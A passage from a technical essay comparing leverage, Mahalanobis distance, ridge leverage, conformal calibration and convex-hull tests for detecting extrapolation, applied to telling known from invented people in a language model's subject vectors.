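| 95% chi-squared quantile | 1.37 | No |
| 3p/n | 1.50 | No |
| Largest leave-one-out leverage | 2.00 | No |
| 95% F quantile for a new point | 4.22 | No |

**The largest reference leverage.** Dalhousie University's course notes *Leverage* define hidden extrapolation as a leverage above the highest in the dataset. This threshold assumes that we can trust the model even at its most extreme reference point, so a single outlier can make the accepted region much larger. The region is an ellipsoid that extends beyond the convex hull of the reference points. For example, (2.2, 2.2) passes with a leverage of 0.651 but lies outside the hull.

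The comparison also makes new points look slightly too extreme, because including a reference point in the fit lowers its leverage, and new points are not included. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* therefore measures each training case against the mean and covariance of the others. Leave-one-out leverage doesn't require refitting, because a formula in Ding's book implies that leaving a point out changes its leverage from h to h/(1 − h). The highest value among the six points then rises from 0.667 to 2, and (3, 3) no longer stands out.

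A leverage cutoff can be set at a multiple of the average leverage, p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest 2p/n, from experience, for finding unusual points within the reference sample. JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025), the manual for a statistics package, lists 3p/n as a default for new points, alongside the largest reference leverage. These multiples don't require normally distributed data, but how strict they are depends on the number of variables. In a large normal sample, about 8% of cases exceed 2p/n with two variables, and fewer than 0.5% do with twenty.

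Chemists use the same rule to decide which compounds a model applies to. They write the threshold as 3(p + 1)/n because their p counts only the descriptors (measured or calculated properties of a molecule) and not the intercept. *In silico insights into the design of novel NR2B-selective NMDA receptor antagonists* used five descriptors and 26 training compounds, which gives a threshold of 18/26 = 0.69. A training compound would exceed this only if its own measured activity had more than two thirds of the weight in its fitted value. No training, test or newly designed compound exceeded the threshold, and the study concluded that all the predicted activities were reliable, which is too strong because leverage doesn't measure whether predictions are right.

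The threshold exceeds 1 when n is below 3(p + 1). It then cannot flag any training compound, because training compounds' leverages never exceed 1, but it can still flag new compounds. For subject vectors with 4,096 entries, this happens with fewer than 12,291 reference subjects. Every relation in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues has far fewer subjects than that, too few for ordinary leverage to be defined.

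Chemists also apply the rule to models that are not linear regressions. In *Determinants of protein corona adsorption and abundance revealed by interpretable machine learning*, Li, Canchola and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict how much of each protein sticks to a nanoparticle. They calculated leverage from the networks' inputs and found ten samples, just under 3%, above the threshold. For such models, leverage still measures distance from the training data, but σ²h is no longer the variance of the model's prediction.

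If the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution and the sample is large, MD² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables, so a quantile of that distribution can serve as the cutoff. Etherington (2019), in *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, traced a long-standing error in ecology, where researchers and at least one popular software package used one degree of freedom too few. For two variables, the correct 95% cutoff is 5.99, but using one degree of freedom gives 3.84. The point (3, 3), with an MD² of 4.5, is within the correct cutoff but would be flagged as extrapolation under the mistaken one.

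These quantiles adjust for the number of variables, which is useful because MD² grows with that number. A value of 20 is unusually large with two variables but typical with twenty.

With a small sample, the chi-squared cutoff is far too strict because it ignores the error in the estimated mean and covariance. For normal data, Ash and colleagues give the exact distribution of a new point's squared Mahalanobis distance, which is a rescaled F distribution. If we treat the six points as a normal sample, the chance that a new case is as far out as (1.5, −1.5) is about one in 77,000 under the chi-squared distribution and about 4% under the F distribution.

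We can avoid assuming normality by setting the cutoff at, say, the 95th percentile of the reference sample's values. This flags about 5% of the reference sample itself, however good the data are. In *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019) compared cutoffs for the variance of predictions of total nitrogen in 5,031 American lakes. A cutoff at the largest reference value flagged no lakes, the 99th percentile flagged 73 and the 95th percentile flagged 386. They recommend trying several cutoffs and reporting how far each prediction is above the cutoff, since one just over the cutoff is less suspect than one far above it.

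### Predicting a whole vector

A relation map predicts an object vector with thousands of entries, so the uncertainty at a point is a covariance matrix instead of a single variance. Suppose the responses at each reference point have noise with covariance matrix Σ, independent of the noise at other points. The prediction at **x** is a weighted sum of the reference object vectors,

**ô** = Σᵢ aᵢ**o**ᵢ

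The weights aᵢ depend only on **x** and X, so they are the same for every entry of the vector. The covariance of the sum is Σ multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. That sum is

**x**'(X'X)⁻¹X'X(X'X)⁻¹**x** = **x**'(X'X)⁻¹**x** = h(**x**)

so the covariance of the prediction is h(**x**)Σ. A new point changes only the size of the matrix, and its shape stays the same.

Bartley and colleagues reduce such a matrix to one number by taking its trace, which is the sum of the variances, or its determinant, which also reflects the correlations. With m outputs, the trace is h times the trace of Σ, and the determinant is hᵐ times the determinant of Σ. Both rise with h, so they rank points as leverage does, unless the determinant of Σ is zero. One relation map therefore needs only one leverage per subject, however many entries the object vector has.

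This result depends on every output having the same design matrix. Suppose two outputs have independent noise of variance 1, and the second output is missing at ±(2, 2). The regression for the second output then has only four reference points, and (3, 3) and (1.5, −1.5) both have a leverage of 4.75. For the first output, their leverages are still 1.07 and 4.67. The trace and determinant can now also rank points differently. The trace is higher at (3, 3) than at (1.1, −1.1), 5.82 against 5.26, but the determinant is lower, 5.07 against 6.91.

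Bartley and colleagues' joint model predicted nitrogen, phosphorus, chlorophyll and water clarity in lakes, many of which lacked some measurements. With the 95th percentile as the cutoff, the trace flagged 33 lakes and the determinant flagged 37. The two should have agreed almost perfectly if every lake had had complete measurements. Most of the flagged lakes had ordinary values on each variable, so they were again mainly hidden extrapolations.

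A single relation map should have no missing responses, because the language model supplies every entry of each object vector. But if we know some people's occupations and not their native languages, the maps for these two relations will have different reference samples, so Ha Songmin will have a different leverage for each.

The simple form h(**x**)Σ also fails if different outputs use different predictors, or if the amount of noise varies across inputs. In models that predict probabilities, the variance of a prediction can shrink far from the data, because the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. Bartley and colleagues recommend leverage over prediction variance for these models, because the low variance would make extreme points look as if they were close to the data.

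### Outliers and clusters

Leverage and Mahalanobis distance both summarize the reference sample by one mean and one covariance matrix, which a few bad points can distort. For example, adding a mistaken reference point at (3, −3) makes the variance across the diagonal much larger, and the leverage of (1.5, −1.5) drops from 4.67 to 0.28, which is below average. The mistaken point is still easy to find because its leverage of 0.95 exceeds the 2p/n cutoff of 0.86.

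A mistake is harder to detect when it occurs twice. Each copy then has a leverage of only 0.49, well under the new 2p/n cutoff of 0.75 and lower than the 0.57 of the genuine point (2, 2). Statisticians call this masking, where outliers distort the estimates so much that the outliers themselves look normal. According to the Dalhousie notes, r identical cases can each have a leverage of at most 1/r. The opposite problem is swamping, which *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) defines as outliers making regular observations look like outliers.

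A common remedy is the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for a subset of the data, usually at least half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, then calculates the mean and covariance from that subset. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) applies it to measurements of wines. None of the ordinary Mahalanobis distances was exceptionally large, but the robust distances revealed eight outliers. A reference sample of names could also contain hidden outliers if the language model confuses several of the people with something else, as it seemed to do with Rolf Thommessen and the law firm.

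Mahalanobis distance can be misleading when the reference points form clusters, even if every point is correct. For example, two equal-sized groups of people might have vectors with means of −10 and 10 in some direction, and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The overall standard deviation is then about 10, so a vector at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, though it is ten within-group standard deviations from either mean. A vector at 14 has a larger distance, about 1.4, though it is only four within-group standard deviations from the nearer mean.

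The low leverage in the gap between the clusters is correct if the relation is a straight line, because the data on both sides then determine the fitted value there very well. If the relation might be curved, that value is much less certain. For example, nine of the wooden beams have a moisture content of either 8.8 to 8.9 or 10.5 to 11.1, and only beam 6, at 9.9, lies in between. Beam 6 has the lowest leverage in the linear regression, 0.148. When the square of moisture is added to the model, as in the Dalhousie notes, its leverage rises to 0.616 because it now largely determines how much the curve bends.

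Distance from the overall mean works best when the reference sample forms a single cluster. When there are several clusters, we can instead measure the distance to the nearest cluster's mean. Some out-of-distribution detectors for image classifiers do this, treating each class as a cluster. We can also measure the distance to the nearest individual case, which JMP offers as an option.

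## What changes when there are fewer known entities than dimensions?

The previous section's example had more points than variables, with six points and two variables. The dataset of Hernandez and colleagues has fewer points than variables, since each relation has at most 994 subjects and each of GPT-J's subject vectors has 4,096 entries. A reference sample of known people, those for whom GPT-J gives the correct answer, would be smaller still. Hernandez and colleagues report that GPT-J gave the correct native language for about 720 of 919 people, the correct mother for about 183 of 994, and the correct birth year for 11 of 19 presidents.

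When X has fewer rows than columns, X'X and the covariance matrix S are both singular, meaning they have no inverse, so the formulas for leverage and Mahalanobis distance are undefined. There are several ways to repair the formulas, and the choice can change which points count as unusual.

### Every reference point has a leverage of 1

Many sets of coefficients now fit the reference data equally well. A common choice is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) notes that ridge regression approaches this fit as its penalty goes to zero. Because X'X has no inverse, the fit uses a pseudo-inverse, (X'X)†, which inverts X'X in the directions that the reference points span and is zero in all others. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (2022) extends leverage in the same way, which gives **x**'(X'X)†**x**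 for a new point **x**.

Suppose the rows of X are linearly independent, so no reference vector is a weighted sum of the others. The minimum-norm fit then matches any set of responses exactly. Since **ŷ** = H**y** equals **y** for every **y**, the hat matrix H is the identity matrix, and each of its diagonal entries is 1.

A typical person and a very unusual one therefore have the same leverage if both are in the reference sample. The leave-one-out correction h/(1 − h) doesn't help, because it now divides by zero.

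### What the pseudo-inverse ignores

A small example without an intercept shows what happens to new points. The reference points are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so X'X has 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table also gives ridge leverage, which the next part explains.

| Point | Pseudo-inverse leverage | Ridge leverage, λ = 1 | Ridge leverage, λ = 100 | Squared distance outside the span |
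|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reference point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| New point (1, 0, 5) | 1 | 25.5 | 0.26 | 25 |
| New point (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| New point (6, 0, 0) | 36 | 18 | 0.36 | 0 |

The pseudo-inverse gives (1, 0, 5) the same leverage as a reference point, although no reference point has any displacement in the third direction. The point (0, 0, 5) is displaced only in that direction and gets a leverage of zero, the lowest possible value.

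This is correct as a statement about variance. The reference data contain no information about the third coefficient, so the minimum-norm fit sets it to zero, and noise in the responses can't change it. But if the true coefficient is 2, the prediction at (1, 0, 5) is wrong by 10 even when there is no noise. This error comes from the choice of fit, and leverage doesn't measure it.

A minimum-norm relation map also discards the component of a subject vector orthogonal to the span of the reference sample, so it predicts the same object vector for any two people whose subject vectors differ only in that component. If the vector of an invented person such as Ha Songmin is unusual only in that component, pseudo-inverse leverage can't detect it.

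### Ridge leverage

Ridge leverage adds a penalty λ to each diagonal entry of X'X before inverting:

h_λ(**x**) = **x**'(X'X + λI)⁻¹**x**

*Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees* (2014) introduced these scores for ridge regression, partly because ordinary leverage is uninformative when every value is 1. In the example, the inverse has 1/(1 + λ), 1/(1 + λ) and 1/λ on its diagonal, so the leverage of (1, 0, 5) is 1/(1 + λ) + 25/λ. When λ = 1, this is 25.5, compared with 0.5 for a reference point. When λ = 100, it is 0.26, compared with 0.01. A fixed cutoff of 1 would therefore flag the new point when λ = 1 but accept it when λ = 100.

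A Bayesian reading explains the difference. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we believe each coefficient is normally distributed around zero with variance σ²/λ. After we see the data, the mean at **x** has posterior variance σ²h_λ(**x**). With λ = 1, the unseen third coefficient could easily be as large as σ, so moving five units in that direction adds 25σ² to the variance. With λ = 100, we assume it is probably within σ/5 of zero, and the same move adds only 0.25σ². We can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because they contain no information about that coefficient.

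Setting the cutoff relative to the average leverage solves part of the problem. In *On Fast Leverage Score Sampling and Optimal Learning*, Rudi, Carratino and colleagues (2018) call the sum of the reference points' ridge leverages the effective dimension. It replaces p in the average leverage p/n. A cutoff of three times the average would be 1.5 for λ = 1 and 0.03 for λ = 100, so it would flag (1, 0, 5) with either λ.

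But λ also changes the ranking. The point (1, 0, 5) has a higher leverage than (6, 0, 0) when λ = 1 and a lower one when λ = 100. A small λ puts nearly all the weight on displacement outside the span. When λ is very large, ridge leverage is close to the squared length of the vector divided by λ, so it hardly depends on the directions in which the reference sample varies.

One way to choose λ is the rule in *Ridge Leverage Score Sampling for ℓp Subspace Approximation* (2024), which takes the squared variation left over after the k main directions and divides it by k. This keeps the sum of the ridge leverages at or below 2k, so with 500 reference people and k = 20, the average leverage would be at most 0.08. The rule is meant for picking rows that summarize a large matrix, and there is no particular reason why it should be good at revealing unknown entities. We could also use the λ that makes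 the relation map predict best. Lu and colleagues report that on held-out real subjects from 28 relations, ridge regression with λ = 1 reduced the average squared error by 62% to 84% compared with the minimum-norm fit, depending on the language model. That is a good reason to use ridge regression for the map, but it doesn't show how large the coefficients are in directions that the reference sample never covered.

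Values of λ from different papers may not be comparable. Rudi and colleagues multiply their penalty by n, so with 500 reference people their λ = 1 is a penalty of 500 in the formula above. They also use an equivalent formula that is faster with few reference points, and for a new point it becomes

h_λ(**x**) = [**x**'**x** − **x**'X'(XX' + λI)⁻¹X**x**]/λ

The matrix to invert now has one row per person, so with 500 people it is 500 by 500 instead of 4,096 by 4,096. As λ goes to zero, the expression in square brackets approaches the squared distance from **x** to the span of the reference points.

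### Shrinking the covariance matrix

Ash and colleagues repair Mahalanobis distance instead, in a method they call Regularized T². (Hotelling's T² is here another name for the squared Mahalanobis distance.) They replace the sample covariance matrix S with

(1 − w)S + wD

where D contains the sample variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weight w, between 0 and 1, comes from a formula by the statisticians Schäfer and Strimmer that minimizes the expected squared error of the estimated matrix in large samples. A large w means that we mostly disregard the correlations in the sample, which with few cases may be accidental.

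For example, suppose the two variables are equal in both reference points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but not in the new point, (1, −1). With the pseudo-inverse, the new point's squared distance is 0. Shrinkage with w = 0.1 gives 10, compared with 0.53 for a reference point. With w = 0.5 the figures are 2 and 0.67, and with w = 1 both are 1. Full shrinkage treats each variable separately, so it can't detect hidden extrapolation. This shrinkage method also requires every variable to vary in the reference sample, so it would not work in the three-variable example, where the third variable is always zero.

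The threshold in Regularized T² is the mean of the training points' T² values plus three standard deviations. Ash and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a known covariance matrix, so they could calculate which new points were extrapolations. They picked the two most strongly correlated variables and moved test points outward from the centre of the data. In every scenario they plotted, the method flagged fewer than 5% of the points that were not extrapolations.

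It was less reliable at finding extrapolation. With 20 variables and 20 training points it detected most extrapolated points, but with 100 variables and far fewer points it missed many. Detection improved with more data and when the variables depended on fewer underlying factors. Ash and colleagues regard this leniency as desirable because a small sample is weak evidence about correlations. But with only a few hundred reference vectors, many invented people may go undetected.

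They also tested T² with a pseudo-inverse. The threshold was too low in one scenario, which caused many false alarms, and too high in another, so the test missed real extrapolation. This happened because all the training points have the same T² when there are fewer points than dimensions, which makes the standard deviation in the threshold zero. Ash and colleagues give the shared T² value as √(2r), where r is the rank of the covariance matrix, but that seems to be a mistake. Setting the leverage h to 1 in the identity h = 1/n + MD²/(n − 1) gives (n − 1)²/n, which is 18.05 for 20 points, while their formula gives 6.2.

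In a test on real data, they used a neural network and records of 6,253 production runs to search for the settings that would minimize defects in steel drive shafts. Without the constraint, the search chose combinations of settings that broke the correlations in the data, but with it, the search found realistic settings that the network rated practically as good. This is encouraging, but with so many runs, the test doesn't cover the case of few points and many dimensions.

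### One score inside the main directions and one outside

Another remedy is to keep only the k principal components with the largest variance and compute leverage within them. This avoids dividing by the tiny variances of the remaining components, which are mostly noise. Hernandez and colleagues had a similar problem when they inverted a relation map to edit the vector for Miles Davis. Their edits improved as they kept more directions, up to about 256, and then got worse.

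Leverage within k components leaves out any part of a point that lies outside them, just as the pseudo-inverse leaves out any part outside the span. *Efficient Anomaly Detection via Matrix Sketching* (Sharan, Gopalan and Wieder, 2018) therefore uses a second score, the squared distance from the point to the space of the k components. Chemists do the same when they check a sample's identity from its spectrum. *Chemometric Methods for Spectroscopy-Based Pharmaceutical Analysis* calls the two scores T² and Q, and *One-Class Genetic Algorithm for Authentication Analysis of Spectrochemical Data* calls them score distance and orthogonal distance. Some out-of-distribution detectors for neural networks also use the part outside the main directions.

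Ridge leverage combines the two scores. Sharan and colleagues show that it is approximately

(leverage within the k components) + (squared distance outside them)/λ

provided that λ is much smaller than the squared singular values of the k components and much larger than the rest. (The squared singular values measure how much the data vary along each component.) With λ = 0.01, this gives 1 + 25/0.01 = 2,501 for the point (1, 0, 5), which is almost exactly its ridge leverage. So λ determines how much a unit of squared distance outside counts relative to leverage inside. With separate scores we don't have to choose this rate, and we can see why the check flagged a point.

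We still have to choose k. Sharan and colleagues require a clear drop in variance after component k, because if components k and k + 1 have equal variance, the data don't determine which directions belong in the subspace. A few hundred people may also be too few to estimate the components well in 4,096 dimensions.

### False alarms for known people

Every reference point lies in the span of the reference sample, so its squared distance from that span is exactly zero. If subject vectors varied equally in all 4,096 directions, the vectors for 689 reference people (three quarters of the 919 in the native-language data) would span about 17% of the dimensions. The vector for another known person from the same population would then have, on average, 83% of its squared length outside the span. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true share is probably smaller,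 but it won't be zero. A threshold set at the largest reference distance, which is zero, would therefore flag nearly every known person outside the sample.

Ridge leverage has the same problem when λ is small. Suppose the next known person in the three-variable example is at (0, 0, 1), as far from the origin as the two reference people and at right angles to both. With λ = 0.01, the reference people each have a leverage of 0.99, while the new person has a leverage of 100, only because the new person wasn't used to compute the scores.

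Leaving out each reference person in turn makes the comparison fairer. Ridge leverage is always below 1 for reference points, so the formula h/(1 − h) works again, and it gives each of the two reference people a leverage of 100 as well. The person at (0, 0, 1) is then ordinary, but the one at (1, 0, 5), with a leverage of 2,501, is still unusual.

The matrix (XX')⁻¹ gives a similar shortcut for distance outside the span. The reciprocal of its i-th diagonal entry is the squared distance from reference point i to the span of the others. In the example, this squared distance is 1 for both reference people, compared with 25 for (1, 0, 5). Shen and colleagues use the same matrix to find how badly the minimum-norm fit predicts each reference point when that point is left out.

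The low false-alarm rate of Regularized T² may not hold for subject vectors, because its threshold also comes from the training points. The simulated test points moved along one pair of variables, while a new person's vector differs from the mean in thousands of entries.

### Calibration on held-out known people

A more general solution is to set the threshold on known people who played no part in computing the score. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) develops this method for any score, however complicated. For subject vectors, it would work as follows:

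1. Collect people whom the model knows by some stated test, and read all their vectors from the same layer and token.
2. Split them at random into a fitting set and a calibration set. From the 720 people whose native language GPT-J got right, we might use 521 for fitting and 199 for calibration.
3. Use only the fitting set to compute the mean, the components and any penalty, then freeze the score.
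4. Compute the score for each calibration person and for the new person.
5. Count the calibration people whose scores are at least as high as the new person's, add 1, and divide by the number of calibration people plus 1. This is the conformal p-value.
6. Flag the new person if the p-value is no higher than the acceptable rate of false alarms.

With 199 calibration people and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the check flags anyone who scores above the tenth highest calibration score. If the new person is known and comes from the same population, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. With two separate scores, we could allow 2.5% for each to keep the total at 5%.

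People set aside for calibration can't be used to improve the fit, which matters in small samples. With n calibration people, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% test needs at least 19 of them. The relation between presidents and their birth years has 19 subjects, and GPT-J answered correctly for 11, so a 5% test there would need people from other relations.

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. If our set has unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low, and every later check will be more likely to raise a false alarm. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* also derives adjusted p-values that, with high probability, are valid for the particular calibration set we have.

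The guarantee depends on the new people resembling the calibration people. If we calibrate on French film actors, the check may flag LeBron James even though the model knows him. The calibration set should also contain only people the model knows, and a correct answer is weak evidence that it knows someone when the name suggests the person's language. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies calibration sets that contain some outliers. If unknown people tend to have higher scores, including them would raise the threshold, and the check would miss more invented people.

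Calibration controls only the false alarm rate. A random score calibrated to flag 5% of known people would also flag only 5% of invented ones. We therefore also need examples of invented people to choose the λ or k that detects them best, and we have to choose it before looking at the calibration set.

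## Do convex hull tests work in high dimension?

A convex hull test doesn't need a threshold, unlike leverage and Mahalanobis distance, whose thresholds must be calibrated on data held out of the reference sample. It only checks whether a new point is inside the hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the reference points. But the test stops being useful at around 20 or 30 dimensions, because with realistic amounts of data nearly every new point, even an ordinary one, is outside the hull.

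### A search for weights

To test a new point **x** against the reference points **x**₁ to **x**ₙ, we look for weights λ₁ to λₙ that satisfy

Σ λᵢ**x**ᵢ = **x**,  Σ λᵢ = 1,  every λᵢ ≥ 0

If such weights exist, **x** is in the hull. The conditions are linear in the weights, so searching for them is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that software solves quickly even with thousands of weights. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, use this approach because constructing the hull takes a long time in high dimension.

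The six-point example had the reference points (2, 2), (1, 1), (0.5, −0.5) and their negatives. The point (1, 0.6) is in their hull because it equals 0.5 × (2, 2) + 0.4 × (0.5, −0.5) + 0.1 × (−2, −2). The point (1.3, 0.5) is outside, which we can prove by calculating 5a − 3b for each point (a, b). The result is at most 4 at all six reference points, and therefore at any weighted average of them, but it is 5 at (1.3, 0.5). Every point outside the hull can be separated from the reference points by a linear expression like this. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) tests membership by searching for such an expression.

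For a relation map, membership has a simple meaning. If an invented person's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of real people, an affine map gives

W(Σ λᵢ**s**ᵢ) + **b** = Σ λᵢ(W**s**ᵢ + **b**)

The prediction for the invented person is therefore the same weighted average of the predictions for the real people. We can reproduce a vector outside the hull, if at all, only by giving some real people negative weights.

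### The hull and the leverage ellipsoid

Leverage also depends on weights. It is the sum of the squared weights that the regression gives to the reference responses when it predicts at **x**. With an intercept, these weights also add up to 1 and reproduce **x**, and they have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that do both. Unlike convex hull weights, they can be negative. At (1.3, 0.5), for example, the reference point (−0.5, 0.5) has a weight of −0.23, and the leverage is 0.568.

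The point (1.3, 0.5) has leverage below 0.667, the largest leverage among the reference points, so a leverage test with that threshold would accept it, although the hull test rejects it. The leverage test can't reject a point that the hull test accepts, because the ellipsoid of points it accepts is convex and contains all the reference points, so it contains their hull.

Brooks et al. (1988), in *Characterizing the Domain of a Regression Model*, compared the convex hull with several common estimates of where a regression applies, and gave a simple procedure for using the hull instead. The hull is stricter than the ellipsoid, but not always better. If the relation is linear, there is little reason to reject the prediction at (1.3, 0.5), because it is more certain than the one at the reference point (0.5, −0.5).

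The hull also has some of the weaknesses of Mahalanobis distance. It includes the empty space between two clusters of reference points, and a single bad point can enlarge it greatly. For example, if we add the mistaken reference point (3, −3), the hull expands to include (1.5, −1.5), halfway between that point and the centre.

### Distance to the hull

Yousefzadeh also measures how far outside the hull a point lies, by minimizing

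‖**x** − Σ λᵢ**x**ᵢ‖²

under the same conditions on the weights. This is a least-squares problem with constraints, and it gives zero for any point in the hull. The hull point nearest to (1.3, 0.5) is about (1.15, 0.59), at a distance of 0.17.

Distance to the hull can rank points differently from leverage. The points (3, 3) and (1.5, −1.5) are both 1.41 from the hull, but their leverages are 1.07 and 4.67. The data vary much less in one direction than in the other, and ordinary distance doesn't adjust for this. We could rescale the data so that every direction has the same variance, but this requires an invertible covariance matrix.

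When the reference sample has fewer people than the vectors have dimensions, the hull has no volume. It lies within the span of the reference vectors, so a new vector with any component outside that span is outside the hull. By Pythagoras, the new vector's squared distance to the hull is its squared distance to the span plus the squared distance from its projection onto the span to the hull. A yes-or-no hull test on the full vectors would therefore flag practically every known person who isn't in the reference sample, as would a threshold of zero on distance from the span.

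### How many reference points would be enough?

A convex hull needs far more points than dimensions before it is likely to contain a new point. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, quote a threshold of N = 2^(d/2)/d, which they attribute to Bárány and Füredi. As they state it, if we draw points uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point is almost certainly inside the hull of N earlier ones when N is above the threshold, and almost certainly outside when N is below it. The threshold is about 51 points for 20 dimensions and about 10¹³ for 100.

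These numbers are far too low because the theorem concerns points already in the sample, not a new point. Bárány and Füredi showed that one sample point is likely to lie in the hull of the others once the sample has about 2^(d/2) points, up to a power of d. Any of the N sample points could be that point, so this happens long before any particular new point is likely to be in the hull.

*Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives the sample size above which the convex hull of a sample is likely to contain a new point from the same distribution. In d dimensions, this is roughly d^(d/2) points for a uniform distribution on a ball and e^(d/2) for a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction.

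| Dimensions | 2^(d/2)/d, as quoted | e^(d/2), normal distribution | d^(d/2), uniform ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 150 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 51 | 22,000 | 10¹³ |
| 30 | 1,100 | 3.3 million | 10²² |
| 100 | 10¹³ | 5 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁰⁰ |

All these formulas describe what happens as d grows without limit, so they are only rough guides at 10 or 20 dimensions.

The ball needs so many points because nearly all its volume is close to the surface. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume is in the outer 5% of the radius, which a hull with flat faces easily misses. A cube or a simplex (the d-dimensional equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron) needs fewer points. According to *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020), a number exponential in d is enough for the hull to fill nearly all of either shape.

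Even a hull that fills nearly the whole space can exclude new cases. Bonnet and colleagues cite a result that the hull of about 1.21^d random corners of a d-dimensional cube fills nearly the whole cube. In 100 dimensions that is about 250 million corners. But a corner is never a weighted average of other corners, so the next random corner will be outside the hull unless it repeats an earlier one.

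### Do neural networks interpolate?

Balestriero and colleagues dispute the common claim among machine-learning researchers that neural networks interpolate between their training examples. They define interpolation as prediction for a point in the convex hull of the training set. To test the claim on learned representations, they used ResNet-18, an image network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. ResNet-18 computes 512 features for each image. They selected 10, 20 or 30 of these features at random and counted how many test images were in the hull of the training images.

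| Dataset | Training images | In the hull, 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

This contradicts the quoted threshold, which implies that 1,092 training images should be enough for 30 features. Even e^(d/2) seems too low for real data. At 20 features it gives 22,000 images, but the convex hull of a million ImageNet images contained only 26% of the test images.

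Adding features cannot bring a point into the hull, so with all 512 features the test would reject at least as many images. These test images come from the same collections as the training images, so every rejection is a false alarm if the hull is used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Learned features don't solve the problem. When Balestriero and colleagues used a random projection to reduce the raw pixels to 30 dimensions, 15% of CIFAR and 22% of ImageNet test images were in the hull, more than with the trained network's features.

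They conclude that networks nearly always extrapolate in this sense. They also argue that being outside the hull is a poor guide to performance, since networks are still accurate on such images.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that earlier convex hull tests were run in the wrong space. Suppose that a layer has two activations, cos θ and sin θ, and that the training examples have θ = 0° and θ = 90°. A new example at 45° is halfway between them in θ, but its activations are (0.71, 0.71). The hull of the training activations is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), so the new example is outside it.

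In one simulation, Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a curve that bends through all d dimensions, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially with d. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it did not change the number needed. Having few underlying dimensions therefore helps a hull test only if the data lie in a flat subspace, or if we can find coordinates that flatten them.

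Bonnasse-Gahot looked for such coordinates with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed the 128 activations in the last hidden layer of several small image classifiers, and the classifiers then used the reconstructions in place of the original activations. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and the more accurate classifiers needed fewer. With eight or fewer numbers, nearly all test images were in the hull of the training images, so these networks interpolate by the same definition.

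Both results can be right, because a nonlinear change of coordinates can move a point into or out of the hull, although rotating or stretching the space cannot. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder learned only from training images, which is a drawback for detection. An unusual input may differ from those images mainly in what the compression discards, and it could then land in the middle of the hull. The experiments used ordinary test images, so they don't show how often this would happen.

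### Does being outside the hull predict errors?

Bonnasse-Gahot also compared hull membership with distance as predictors of error. When the autoencoder reduced each image to 16 numbers, about half of the test images were in the hull. A logistic regression used hull membership, distance to the nearest training image, and their interaction to predict whether the classifier was right. Distance contributed most. Membership seemed to help in some settings, but not reliably. The classifier made more errors on images far from any training image, even when they were in the hull, and was usually right on images just outside the hull but near a training image.

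Zeni and colleagues found something similar in models that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. Nearly all their test cases were outside the hull, so membership gave no information about accuracy. They estimated instead how densely the training data filled the space around each test case:

density = (k − 1)/(MV)

Here M is the number of training points and V is the volume that the k nearest ones occupy, with k chosen separately for each case. Errors in the predicted forces increased as this density fell. The relation was clear in averages over groups of test cases, but density may not predict individual errors well. The relation also differed between materials and between ways of representing the atoms.

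Yousefzadeh defends the hull as a reference for measuring distance. All CIFAR-10 test images were outside the hull, even when Yousefzadeh used only the 64 features from the last hidden layer of a trained network. But in pixel space, even the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, less than the average distance of 4,838 between two training images. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond it, such as when a classifier of everyday objects receives an X-ray. The boundary of that scope is left to judgment, so the test again needs a threshold, which it was supposed to avoid.

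The direction out of the hull may also matter. The hull point nearest to a test image is a mixture of a few training images, 26 in one case, and the difference between that point and the test image relates to the object in the picture. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with its nearest hull point, and a classifier's accuracy dropped from above 90% to 33%. They take this as evidence that the part of an image outside the hull matters for classifying it.

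The drop could also have happened simply because the mixtures look blurred and the classifier had probably never seen such images. Either way, the result counts against the membership test, because the test would reject the original images, which the classifier usually got right, and accept the mixtures, which it usually got wrong.

### When is the hull test guaranteed to work?

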